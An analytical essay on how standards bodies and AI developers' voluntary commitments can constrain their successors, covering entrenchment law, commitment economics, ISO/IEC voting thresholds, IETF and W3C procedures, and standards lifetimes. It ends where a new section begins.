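# How far present standards and commitments can constrain future standards bodies and developers

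## Standards, commitments and the problem of binding a successor

A technical standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow so that, for example, two computers can exchange a file. The standards bodies that write them include ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), which work internationally; CEN and CENELEC, which work in Europe; IEEE, an association of engineers; and the IETF, which maintains the protocols of the internet. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also published commitments about how they will test and restrict those systems. The people who write standards and commitments will be in charge for a limited time, and they want these documents to shape what happens afterwards. How far people can bind their successors is an old question in law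 and economics, and most of the tools for answering it come from those fields.

### Standards and promises

The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, officially defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (*standard*, 2013). The wording comes from a guide by ISO/IEC (2004). The two organisations finished reviewing that guide in February 2026 and confirmed it, keeping a definition more than twenty years old that they were free to rewrite. Many old standards survive because the bodies that could change them choose to keep them.

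Working groups do most of the drafting, and ISO (2026) told its committees in May that every project must now belong to one. Under the current procedures of ISO/IEC (2026), a committee of national bodies sets up a working group for a specific project and appoints its convenor. Each term lasts up to three years, and the committee can renew it without limit. Most members are experts who are appointed by a national body but sit in a personal capacity. The group works by consensus and sends its recommendations to the parent committee. Six months after the group's last project ends, the central office disbands it unless someone justifies keeping it. So the experts who drafted a text may well have dispersed by the time anyone wants to change it.

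A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. The main example in AI is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is among the best known, and the company has revised it several times, drawing some criticism. A commitment states what one company will do, whereas a standard describes how anyone may do something and is binding only if a law or contract requires it. Committee members who often compete with each other must agree to adopt a standard and agree again to undo it, but a company can write its commitment alone and can also change it alone unless something outside the company prevents that.

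An earlier standard or commitment may constrain four kinds of party. The body that issued a standard must follow its own procedures to change it, even after its membership has changed, but it can usually amend those procedures too. A different standards body has no obligation to the first, and respects the earlier standard only because a conflict would hurt its own users. A developer that made a promise is publicly tied to it. A developer that made no promise isn't bound by anyone else's, unless a law or a large customer makes the promise a condition for everyone. When people say a pledge "binds the industry", they usually mean only the companies that signed it.

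### Forbidden, or merely expensive

*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes two ways a legislature could keep bicycles out of a park. It could ban them with a law that only a two-thirds majority may repeal, or it could replace the smooth paths with gravel. If a simple majority wanted the bicycles back years later, they would stay out in both cases, because the majority would lack the votes to repeal the ban and would be unwilling to pay for new concrete to replace the gravel.

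The two-thirds clause is a formal bar, a rule or legal duty that forbids a later decision-maker to change course. The gravel is a deterrent, which leaves a later decision-maker free to depart from the earlier decision but makes them lose something by doing so. Posner and Vermeule accept that the two differ in logic but deny that the difference matters for policy. They ask why a legislature that may lay gravel may not also pass the clause. Levinson and Sachs (2015) call the pair formal and functional entrenchment, and they too find only an "uneasy case" for policing the formal kind alone. The difference matters a good deal for prediction, though, because a deterrent stops working once the gain from changing exceeds the loss or someone else offers to cover it, while a bar lasts until somebody with the power to lift it does so or people stop obeying it.

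Bars are also harder to design than they look. If the two-thirds clause protects only the ban, a simple majority can repeal the clause and then the ban, so the clause must protect itself too. The US Senate's rules do this: one requires sixty votes to end a debate, and another keeps all the rules in force until the Senate changes them in the way the rules provide. Posner and Vermeule reported in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed these rules. But in 2013 and again in 2017, simple majorities avoided the sixty-vote requirement for nominations by voting to reinterpret the rule without changing its text.

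Posner and Vermeule anticipated that a later legislature could evade an entrenched rule without openly repealing it. Faced with a ban on bicycles in parks, it could define a bicycle as a two-wheeler built before 1900 and let all the others in, or order the park police to concentrate on litter. They answer that lawyers and judges deal with such disguised conflicts all the time. That is a reasonable answer for statutes, but there is often no judge to interpret a company's promise about its own conduct, and the company itself decides what the terms mean.

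Most standards and nearly all voluntary commitments rest on cost. A rough test then predicts what will happen. A later actor departs when

G > S + P + L + R

where G is the gain from changing, S the cost of switching (redesign, retraining, lost compatibility), P the cost of getting the change through the procedures, L the legal cost and R the cost to reputation. All five are what the actor itself expects to gain or lose. Harm to other people counts only so far as they can make the actor feel it.

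In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised outside testers six weeks with every new model before release. Its new managers would gain $30 million by releasing the next model at once. Breaking the promise would cost them $2 million in rearranged plans, $1 million in board time and internal argument, and $15 million in lost trust. Their lawyers see a 10% chance of a $50 million penalty, so L, the expected penalty, is $5 million. The total cost of $23 million is less than the gain, so the managers break the promise. If the chance of a penalty were 30%, L would be $15 million and the total $33 million, and they would keep the promise even though its wording was the same. A rival that had made no such promise could release at once without any of these costs.

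A formal bar that nobody in the actor's position can lift makes P or L in effect infinite. One that the actor can vote away only adds to P, and possibly not by much. The Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985 capped the US federal deficit and relied on the political consequences of exceeding the caps. Congress could raise them by simple majority and, as Posner and Vermeule note, did so several times.

### Reasons to tie one's own hands

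People might add to these costs on purpose because the power to constrain an opponent can depend on the power to bind oneself, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows this. Announcing that $16,000 is final achieves nothing, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher if pressed. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would now cost him $21,500, which is more than it is worth to him. He would now refuse to pay more than $16,000, so the seller must accept that price or keep the house.

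Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. One remedy is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be too expensive. The strength of a public promise likewise depends on who can release the promisor and how easily the promisor can reach them, since one government office is easier to renegotiate with than ten thousand customers.

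Where no such bet is available, one can pledge a reputation. Schelling thought this a potent method and sometimes the only one, but it needs publicity, because the audience has to see both the original position and the final outcome. He also thought that firm commitments usually rest on a principle, because people can ask why an odd figure such as $2.07½ an hour should not be a few cents less. Somebody who has to back down, he observed, wants an excuse, preferably a new reading of the old commitment under which the retreat counts as compliance. Vague words make this easier. If "productivity" has several meanings, union members cannot tell whether their negotiators stuck to a commitment based on it.

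Schelling's bargainer binds himself to influence someone else. The philosopher Jon Elster began instead with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated constitutions as a similar case, in which a nation binds itself. He retracted much of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), arguing that people who write constitutions mostly bind others, including political opponents and later generations who never agreed to be bound. Standards and corporate pledges are closer to constitutions than to Ulysses's case. The chief executive who signs a pledge, for example, may have left the company by the time the pledge becomes hard to keep.

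The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker can have reason to abandon an earlier plan even when nobody's values change and the policymaker understands the economy perfectly. Suppose it is best that nobody builds on a certain flood plain, but that once houses stand there, dams are worth their cost. The government announces that it will build no dams. Builders expect it to change its mind once the houses are up, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to withdraw protection and let everyone use it, but if inventors expected the government to do this, there would be fewer inventions.

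The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be policy in two periods, x₁ and x₂ what private people do in each, and S the social objective (S no longer stands for switching cost). People look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and their second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who waits for the second period and then does what is best takes x₁ as settled, and picks the π₂ for which

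(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The plan that was best from the beginning has an extra term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

What people expect of tomorrow's policy affects what they do today. By tomorrow they have already acted, so the policymaker no longer takes that effect into account. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even when the policymaker is neither stupid nor short-sighted, because no mechanism makes a later policymaker count an effect that is already in the past. A standards body can face the same problem. It wants firms to build on version one, and they will do so more readily if they expect version two to be compatible. Once they have built on version one, the best version two may be an incompatible one.

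Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone would notice a departure, and arrangements that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For instance, Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. The St. Louis Fed explains in *Rules vs. Discretion* that such rules can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as the responses are set out in advance.

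### Legislatures, and what contracts add

Legislatures are the hard case because an ordinary legislature is supposed to have no power over the next one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996) includes a short history of this doctrine. The English jurist William Blackstone made the classic argument for it in 1765. He said that a parliament is sovereign and has no superior on earth, but an earlier parliament that could bind it would be its superior. American courts kept the rule but qualified it. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that one legislature may repeal what another has passed, but held that Georgia could not take back land that an earlier legislature had granted, since "the past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power". He also relied on the federal Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts.

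Posner and Vermeule want to discard the rule that a legislature may not bind its successors. They argue that equality between legislatures does not support the rule, because letting every legislature bind its successors would also treat them all alike. They add that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make a law lapse on a set date unless the next legislature renews it. Earlier legislatures constrain later ones in any case, because they act when less law is already in place. Entrenchment can also be useful, since a government that cannot easily repudiate its debts will borrow more cheaply.

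The comparison with sunset clauses is the weakest of these points. A later majority can re-enact a lapsed law by an ordinary vote, but it cannot repeal an entrenched law that way. Posner and Vermeule reply that this objection assumes the power in dispute. That is true as a matter of doctrine, but the later majority would still find it much harder to undo an entrenched law than to restore a lapsed one. The historical record does not settle the matter either. The Acts of Union with Scotland and Ireland contained terms that Parliament meant to be permanent, and nineteenth-century statutes overrode some of them. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey took this as proof that Parliament cannot bind itself, while Posner and Vermeule emphasize that the terms outlasted many constitutions. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied to them in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Gilbert (2019) still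 complained in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* that legal scholars had made little progress on the tension between giving people laws they can rely on and letting majorities have their way.

Blackstone's argument does not fully apply to standards bodies, because they have superiors, namely their members, a charter and the law of their host country. A parent committee can bind a working group in a way that an earlier working group cannot, just as company boards sign contracts that later boards must honour.

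Contracts can constrain governments too, and *Winstar* is the leading example. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the federal deposit insurer lacked the money to close every failed thrift (a savings bank that lends mainly for housing). Regulators persuaded healthier firms and outside investors to take over failing thrifts by promising that they could count "supervisory goodwill" towards their required capital. This goodwill was the excess of the purchase price over the fair value of the identifiable assets. In 1989 Congress forbade the practice. Three thrifts sued, though regulators had already seized and liquidated two of them.

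Seven of the nine justices found the government liable. Justice David Souter's lead opinion stressed that nobody claimed the contracts had stopped Congress from changing the law. The regulators had promised something outside their control, like the man in Oliver Wendell Holmes's example who promises that it will rain tomorrow, and had taken on the risk that it would not happen. Congress kept its power to change the law but the government owed damages, so in the terms of the departure test, the contracts raised L without creating a bar.

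Still, large enough damages can come close to preventing a government from changing the law. Courts will not find that a government has surrendered its sovereign power unless it did so in unmistakable terms, and Souter accepted that some money claims amount to such a surrender. He pointed to an earlier case about a law that stopped states from withdrawing their employees from Social Security. Compensation there would have meant returning the contributions the law required. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, doubted the distinction between paying and being bound, because nearly every contract about future conduct essentially means accepting liability for not performing. He thought the regulators' promise was unmistakable anyway. On either view, someone had given something in exchange for the promise and could sue, which is usually not true of a safety policy that a company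 publishes on its website.

### The later decision-maker knows more

One objection to all of this is that the person doing the binding knows less than the person who will be bound. Posner and Vermeule discuss the democratic theorists' version, which is that an entrenched law prevents a later majority from using what it has since learned, including about the law's own failures. They answer that this loss must be weighed against the benefits of commitment, and that the balance varies from case to case. That is reasonable, but it leaves the objection strong in any field where knowledge advances quickly.

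Kydland and Prescott do not resolve this problem either. They assumed that policymakers know the size and timing of their policies' effects, to show that discretion goes wrong even then. Their model therefore does not show how much flexibility to give up when policymakers lack that knowledge. They add that steady policies, such as constant tax rates, are safer as long as economists understand the business cycle poorly. That advice suits cases where nobody expects to learn much more soon, and is less suited to a committee whose successor will have five more years of evidence.

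Binding successors to a decision is worthwhile roughly when B > p × D, where B is the value of the reliance it encourages, p is the probability that later knowledge will show the decision to be wrong, and D is the damage from being stuck with it. For a screw thread standard, B is very large and p is very small. For a method of testing AI models, whose abilities change within months, p over the life of an ordinary standard could be close to 1, and D includes the false confidence created by a test that no longer detects anything.

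A legislature can constrain its successors without fully entrenching a law. Posner and Vermeule describe American statutes that a simple majority can repeal, but only explicitly. For example, a later law supersedes the National Emergencies Act only if it refers to the Act and declares that it supersedes it. A later Congress can still act on what it has learned since, as long as it does so openly.

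## What a standards body's own rules let it decide for the future

A working group cannot bind later groups, and at ISO and IEC it cannot bind its own committee. Under the Directives, the procedural rulebook that ISO/IEC reissued in 2026, a working group can only make recommendations, and the committee can give the next project to different people. A group normally disbands soon after its last project, so the one that wrote a standard has probably disbanded by the time somebody proposes changing it ten years later. If the group still exists, it cannot veto the change.

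The committee cannot bind its successor either, because a later committee may start a revision whenever it thinks a change is necessary. But the earlier committee's text stays in force while its successors seek the votes to replace it. How much this constrains them depends on the voting thresholds and on what happens when nobody acts.

A standards body can also influence its successors through the wording it leaves them. *Standards Governance Structures*, a practitioner's guide, says that the company that brings the first draft tends to set the architecture and terminology, because later contributors mostly modify and extend a draft instead of replacing it. The guide is describing a single drafting effort, but a committee that revises a standard normally starts from the last edition, so the effect probably carries over to later drafters. The earlier wording doesn't bind them, since anyone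 with enough votes can override it.

### Undoing an earlier decision, step by step

ISO and IEC deliberately limit their simplest tools for correcting or explaining a published standard. They issue a correction only for an accidental error or ambiguity that could lead somebody to apply the standard wrongly or unsafely, and never to update outdated information. They also answer requests for clarification from users such as testing laboratories, but the answer may not add or change a requirement. On paper, this rules out what the US Senate did in 2013, when a majority changed the meaning of a rule without changing its wording. In practice, the current chair and secretary, together with the central office, decide what counts as a clarification, and none of them has to have been there when the committee wrote the text.

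For a real change the committee needs an amendment or a revision. An amendment is a partial revision, so national bodies can comment only on the part that changes, whereas a revision opens the whole document. After two separate amendments, the third must produce a new edition. Both go through the same stages:

1. The committee decides to start, normally by simple majority. It needs two-thirds if the new text will have a wider scope.
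2. A working group drafts until it reaches consensus.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The chair judges whether they have reached consensus and can settle a doubtful case with a two-thirds vote. The chair may also skip this stage.
4. All national bodies vote for 12 weeks on what the Directives call the enquiry draft.
5. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, the central office publishes it. If it does need them, the chair usually sends the revised text to a second and final vote, which lasts six weeks.

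Consensus here means that no important group of stakeholders sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. It does not require unanimity, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. The committee's leaders must hear the objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but they need not succeed. They alone decide whether the opposition is broad enough to prevent consensus.

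The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, or the enquiry stage after 30. The secretary can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. These deadlines can help people who want to block a revision, because the old edition stays in force if the project is cancelled. *Standards Governance Structures* describes dominant companies that join a rival's standards effort to slow it down, proposing endless amendments and arguing every procedural point. A company that likes the existing edition could use the same methods against a revision. It would need some allies, since a firm chair can record its objections and carry on.

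Withdrawing a standard is simpler, since a committee can do it by an ordinary decision. If the committee votes by correspondence, the ballot must last at least six weeks.

Appeals protect a minority against the current majority, but a later group that wants to undo an old decision has to win a new vote. A country that participates in a committee can appeal within eight weeks of a decision, first to the parent committee if a subcommittee made it, then to the technical management board, and finally to the organisation's council, whose decision is final. It can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that the decision harms international trade or a public interest such as safety, health or the environment. An appeal over a draft must also raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisation's reputation. Drafting and voting continue during the appeal. A company or user can appeal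 only by persuading a national body to take up the case, and nobody can appeal against a decision made ten years ago.

### Eight votes out of thirty

Every national body may vote on an enquiry draft or a final draft. Those that have undertaken to take an active part in the committee are its P-members. Either draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

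Suppose a committee has 30 P-members, all of them vote, and no other country does. Twenty votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds condition, but the revision needs 23 because it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. A quarter of 30 is 7.5, so eight votes against would stop the draft even if the other 22 members (73%) supported it.

Abstentions shrink the minority needed to block a new edition, because they are not counted. If ten of the 30 members abstain, only 20 votes count and six noes defeat 14 yeses, so a fifth of the committee can preserve the old text. A no vote counts only if the country attaches technical comments, so members who simply prefer the existing edition have to find technical faults in the new one, which experienced standards writers can probably do.

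Votes from outside the committee can help or hurt a draft. If 20 other countries all vote yes, 50 votes are cast, and 11 noes from P-members are below the one-quarter limit of 12.5. Those noes still block the draft, because only 19 of the 30 P-members (63%) are in favour. Eleven outside countries voting no could defeat a draft that all 30 P-members support, because they would cast 27% of the 41 votes.

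Other decisions have lower thresholds. The table again assumes that all 30 P-members vote and nobody else does. A Technical Specification is for a subject still under development or a text that failed to become a full standard. A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent need and lasts at most six years.

| Decision | Yes votes needed | Noes that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a revision with the same scope | 16 | 15 |
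| Start a revision with a wider scope | 20 | 11 |
| Approve the revised standard | 23 | 8 |
| Publish a Technical Specification | 20 | 11 |
| Publish a Publicly Available Specification | 16 | 15 |
| Confirm an existing standard | 16 | 15 |
| Withdraw an existing standard | 16 | 15 |

Adopting a standard takes 23 votes and removing it takes 16. This is the reverse of entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to repeal than to adopt. A majority of 16 to 22 can therefore abolish the old standard but cannot replace it. It could threaten abolition unless the minority accepts the new text, but the threat works only if the majority would rather have no standard than the old one. That will seldom be true where manufacturers have built products to the old standard, so eight members can often keep a text in force that most of the committee would like to change.

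The majority might try to get around them with a document that needs fewer votes. An earlier decision then creates something like a formal bar, because ISO/IEC do not allow either sort of specification to conflict with an existing International Standard. But the bar lasts only as long as that standard. As the rules are written, the same 16 members could withdraw the old standard and then publish their own solution as a Publicly Available Specification. That specification could last at most six years, and they would probably face an appeal.

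A committee can constrain other committees more than its own future decisions. It can ask the technical management boards to give a document "horizontal" status, which suits shared terminology or basic principles. Other committees must take a horizontal document into account in their own work. The committee that owns the document must consult the committees the document affects, and can later revise it like any other.

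### When nobody acts

Most old decisions never face a hostile majority. What they face is a committee with other things to do, and then the default decides.

An ISO or IEC standard has no maximum lifetime and stays in force unless somebody acts. Each standard has a stability date, the end of the year until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. For a first edition, this date can be no more than five years away. At the start of the year in which the date falls, the central office asks national bodies for their views, and the committee must then confirm, amend, revise or withdraw the standard. The committee can confirm a standard any number of times, and can set a new date up to 12 years ahead each time. The ISO/IEC Directives don't provide for automatic withdrawal if the date passes without a decision. The date doesn't bind later committees, which can bring it forward, or revise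 or withdraw the standard before it arrives.

IEEE gives every standard a life of ten years, according to IEEE SA's *Maintenance of IEEE Standards FAQs*. Until 2012 a group could vote to reaffirm a standard unchanged, but IEEE then abolished reaffirmation, and now only a completed revision keeps a standard active. Amendments do not restart the ten years, and IEEE grants no extensions, even when a revision is well advanced. A standard that misses the deadline becomes "inactive-reserved", but it remains active until the IEEE SA Standards Board acts. Under IEEE SA's operations manual, the board considers the transfer at the beginning of the next calendar year.

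The same eight votes have different effects at ISO and IEEE. IEEE requires 75% approval to adopt a new or revised standard, so if 30 people vote on a revision and eight say no, it fails with 73%. At ISO the old standard would remain in force, but at IEEE it becomes inactive after its tenth year. Until then, a minority can also block early withdrawal, which needs 75% approval in a ballot where at least half of those entitled to vote took part. After the tenth year, a minority that wants to save the standard must win 75% approval.

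The ISO default plainly favours past decisions, while the IEEE default favours whoever is in charge in year ten. The IEEE default is milder than it sounds, though. A group that is happy with an old standard can put the same text, with its existing amendments folded in, to a revision ballot. Voters may object to any part of it, but if the ballot succeeds, IEEE publishes it as a new revision. An inactive standard also remains on sale, and a later group may revise it at any time, but IEEE no longer checks its accuracy or amends it. An earlier deadline applies when an IEEE standard is also an American National Standard. The committee should then begin a revision before the fifth anniversary of that approval, or ask for more time, to keep the American National Standards Institute from withdrawing the standard.

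When standards are reconfirmed by default, they can remain in force with nobody maintaining them. The programming language Modula-2 has an ISO standard but no longer has a working group. *A Proposal for a Revision of ISO Modula-2* (2020) describes how the responsible subcommittee tends to reconfirm such standards at each review, though it could withdraw them for lack of experts to examine them properly. The main difficulty it identifies for a revision is finding enough collaborators to form a new group, rather than the technical work. Under the present rules, a committee with 17 or more P-members needs experts from at least five of them, unless the technical management board makes an exception. Changing Modula-2 is not forbidden, but the old text stays because too few people want to do the work.

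### The IETF and the W3C

The IETF has no members and does not count votes. *Standards Governance Structures* calls it the extreme case of openness, in which individuals take part and decide by rough consensus. Under the IETF's 1998 working group guidelines, 51% agreement is not rough consensus, 99% is more than enough, and the chair judges anything in between. The minority needed to block a draft therefore has no fixed size. A few people with a serious technical objection may stop a draft, while a larger number who merely dislike it may not.

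Each IETF group works under a charter that sets its scope and goals, and it normally closes when it has met them. The IETF's documents, called RFCs, never change after publication. A later RFC can "update" an earlier one by changing or adding to part of it, or "obsolete" it by replacing it, and the old text remains available. A different group can do this years later without asking the original authors. For example, in 1999 the IETF published a version of the specification for HTTP/1.1, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It replaced that version with six documents in 2014 and replaced those in 2022. The IETF can also mark a standard as "Historic" when it no longer wants anyone to use it, as it did in 2021 with versions 1.0 and 1.1 of TLS, which encrypts web traffic.

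An IETF standard keeps its status if nobody acts. RFC 2026, the 1996 process document, required the steering group to review standards that had stayed at one of the lower maturity levels for two years, and to repeat the review every year. In 2011 the IETF dropped the requirement, noting that the reviews had not taken place and that this had caused no harm. Its default favours existing standards even more than ISO's, which requires a committee to review each document periodically. However, eight national votes cannot block a successor at the IETF.

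Anyone who disagrees with an IETF decision can appeal without going through a national body. The appeal goes first to the working group's chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the IETF's steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. It must be filed within two months of the decision becoming public. The trustees of the Internet Society hear only complaints that the procedures themselves are unfair or inadequate.

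The W3C, which publishes web standards called Recommendations, can mark an old one as superseded, obsolete or rescinded. It marks a Recommendation as superseded when it would prefer people to adopt a newer version. It marks one as obsolete when too few people use it to justify still recommending it, and it can restore that document if use picks up. It rescinds a Recommendation when it no longer endorses the content and does not expect to restore it, which also ends the grant of new patent licences under its policy. The W3C marked HTML 4.01, the 1999 version of the language of web pages, as superseded only in 2018, long after browsers had adopted newer versions. In the same year it marked as obsolete P3P, a 2002 Recommendation that let websites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read.

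A minority at ISO can keep an old text in place, but W3C rules let a much smaller minority make all the members reconsider one. Anyone may ask the responsible working group to change a Recommendation's status. If the group refuses or no longer exists, the request can go to the W3C's technical architecture group. If that group also refuses, the W3C must put the question to all its member organisations' representatives once 5% of them support the request.

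### Changing the rules themselves

All these thresholds last only as long as the rules that set them. Those rules bind committees fairly firmly but hardly constrain the bodies above them. At ISO and IEC, committees cannot change the Directives they work under. The two organisations' technical management boards must both approve any change, and either those boards or the chief executives can authorise a departure from the rules in a particular case.

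The 2026 edition shows how much those boards can alter at once. It replaced separate supplements with the first common set of procedures for ISO and IEC. In slides explaining the new edition to Japanese participants, Japan's standards committee and standards association point to the automatic cancellation of late projects and a compulsory open call whenever a convenor's term ends (JISC/JSA, 2026). In 2020, the Modula-2 paper described a review every five years, but a committee can now confirm a standard for up to 12 years. Thousands of existing standards may therefore go longer between reviews, without any change to their text.

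Private consortia can protect their founders much more strongly, because they write their own constitutions. *Standards Governance Structures* describes founding companies that keep their board seats for as long as they remain members, regardless of elections. It also describes the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the copy protection on DVDs. The film industry held six of the twelve board seats, and consumer electronics makers and computer companies held three each. On certain questions, each industry voted separately and a proposal needed the support of all three, so any one of them could block a change to the existing arrangement.

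Old agreements can also last because nobody understands them. The same guide describes a contract from the early 2000s between two rival technology companies that ran to more than thirty pages and took over a year to negotiate. Lawyers copied clauses from agreements like this into later ones. The new participants did not know what fear had prompted the clauses, and nobody wanted to reopen the text.

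CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures in 2025 while their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was still drafting standards that the European Commission had requested to support the EU's AI Act. The standards were due by August 2025. In April, Euronews (2025) reported that CEN-CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026 and was already taking "extraordinary measures" to shorten it. Slides in the files of the Council of the EU put the first deliveries in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. The difficulties they listed included the novelty of the subject and the many experts who had joined without having drafted a standard before.

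On 30 September 2025 the technical board that oversees JTC 21 stopped registering new AI proposals outside the Commission's request. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), these proposals must wait until the responsible working group has dealt with all the comments from the public enquiry on the requested standards. Between 14 and 16 October the technical boards allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote, called the Formal Vote. The boards also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

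Several people inside the process objected. The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that members of the technical committee had warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) also reported opposition from several of the key people involved. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* argues that the boards gave way to pressure from the Commission and handed the work to a smaller and less accountable group. Supporters thought the short cuts were necessary to fit the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the package exceptional and repeated the organisations' commitment to inclusive standards.

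The warnings about consensus were predictions, and a draft still had to pass the enquiry vote. But members did lose the chance to reject the text after the drafters had incorporated the comments. ISO and IEC also let a draft skip the second vote, but only if it needs no technical changes after the first. Under the European measure, as ETUC describes it, a positive enquiry vote is enough. A country that voted yes expecting improvements would have no second vote in which to object if they weren't made.

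The experts had joined under one set of rules, but the boards above them decided that they had to finish under another. This is a problem for anyone who relies on procedure to protect a compromise. In the departure test's terms, the boards lowered P, the difficulty of getting a change through, by removing one of the steps. A later board could use the same power to make revising the AI standards faster or slower.

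### How long standards last

Withdrawal rates give some indication of how often later committees use their freedom. *Essential Patents and Standard Dynamics*, by Baron, Pohlmann and Blind, is the largest study of standards in information and communication technology. It covers 3,551 standards, in 4,671 versions, that ISO, IEC, IEEE, CEN and the International Telecommunication Union issued between 1988 and 2008, and follows them until 2010. By then, the standards bodies had withdrawn 1,709 of the versions (37%) but only 367 of the standards (10%).

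The study counts a standard as upgraded when a new version takes over from the old one, and as replaced when the body withdraws it with no direct successor. For example, MPEG-2 Video received a new version in 2000 that combined the corrections and amendments made since 1996, and equipment built to the new version still worked with existing discs and players. The data cover 36,179 standard-years (one standard in force for one year), with an average of roughly five versions withdrawn and one standard abandoned per hundred standard-years. Later committees mostly change the standards they inherit by building on them.

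These averages come from a sample in which many standards were young in 2010 and had had little time to disappear. The sample also leaves out technical fields in which no standard involves declared patents. Bodies replaced versions of a standard at a rate more than 40% higher when companies had declared their patents essential to it, although those standards as a whole were less likely to disappear. Baron and colleagues compared them with similar standards without such patents, but concede that important standards may attract both more patents and more upgrades. In the version of the study published in 2016, they more cautiously describe a correlation between such patents and frequent upgrades.

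Outside information technology, standards last much longer. Tamura (2018), in *Determinants of survival ratio for de jure standards*, examined about 14,000 Japanese Industrial Standards, of which the authorities had withdrawn about 4,500. The law required a review every five years, yet the average standard had been in force for about 30 years and had survived about five reviews. Full lifespans will be longer than this average, because it includes standards that were still in force at the time of the study. Standards for cars and for iron and steel had roughly half the withdrawal risk of civil engineering standards. Measurement standards lasted longer than production or design standards, and standards cited in legislation also tended to last longer.

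Tamura also identified 105 standards related to AI and found that they had significantly shorter lives. This is weak evidence about today's AI standards, because Tamura chose them by title and most dealt with applications such as image processing and databases. But it agrees with Knut Blind's *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, which found that faster technical change shortens the lives of standards and recommended that standards bodies adapt their maintenance to the technology. Tamura wanted this too, but because reviewing long-lived standards less often would free staff to produce new ones.

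These studies do not separate standards that survived because they were still good from those that survived because eight members blocked a replacement or nobody turned up to revise them. Any of these could produce a 30-year average under five-yearly review. The official date of withdrawal also doesn't show when people stopped using a standard. *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards* (2021) surveyed people who write down what a software system is supposed to do, and found some still following IEEE 830, a 1998 guide that IEEE had long since superseded. IEEE could replace the guide by a vote but could not make its readers switch to the new one. The most common reason respondents gave for using a standard was personal choice. On average, a regulator, customer or employer had imposed the standard in only about a third of uses.

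## Why widely used standards are hard to change

The engineers who kept using IEEE's superseded guide to software requirements could do so whatever their colleagues used. People have a much stronger reason to keep an old standard when they use it to connect with each other. No rule forbids them to leave, but anyone who does can no longer connect with those who remain. In the departure test, S, the burden of switching, is high for each user while the others stay and falls as they leave.

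### Network effects

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of this effect. A telephone is more useful when more households have one. The owner of a popular computer has more software to choose from, because programmers write for machines that have sold well. A common car is easier to get repaired, so foreign car makers at first sold less where few garages knew their models. The network consists of all compatible products, whatever their brand. Any stereo can play the same records, so buyers need not care how many people own a particular brand.

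In their model, buyers must choose before they know how large each network will be. A buyer would pay r for a product that nobody else used, plus v(y) for an expected network of y users. Buyers differ in r but agree on v, which rises more and more slowly as the network grows. Firms take these expectations as given and decide how much to sell, and Katz and Shapiro keep only the outcomes in which the expectations come true. If A is the highest r among the buyers and z is the total sales of all firms, firm i can charge

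pᵢ = A + v(yᵢ) − z,

with prices measured net of production costs.

Suppose two firms sell equally good but incompatible products. Each can charge 10, plus the value to each customer of the network they expect its product to have, minus the total number of units both firms sell. A network of 11 users is worth 12 to each of them. If everybody expects firm 1 to win 11 customers and firm 2 to win none, firm 1 does best by selling 11 units at a price of 10 + 12 − 11 = 11. Firm 2 could charge only 10 + 0 − 11 = −1, which is less than its costs, so it stays out and the expectation comes true. If everybody had expected firm 2 to win, it would have won for the same reason. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) likewise describe markets with incompatible networks as prone to tip towards one network, after which newcomers find it hard to enter. A standards body with a better second version therefore has to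 change what people expect as well as publish a good document.

### Ten users and a better standard

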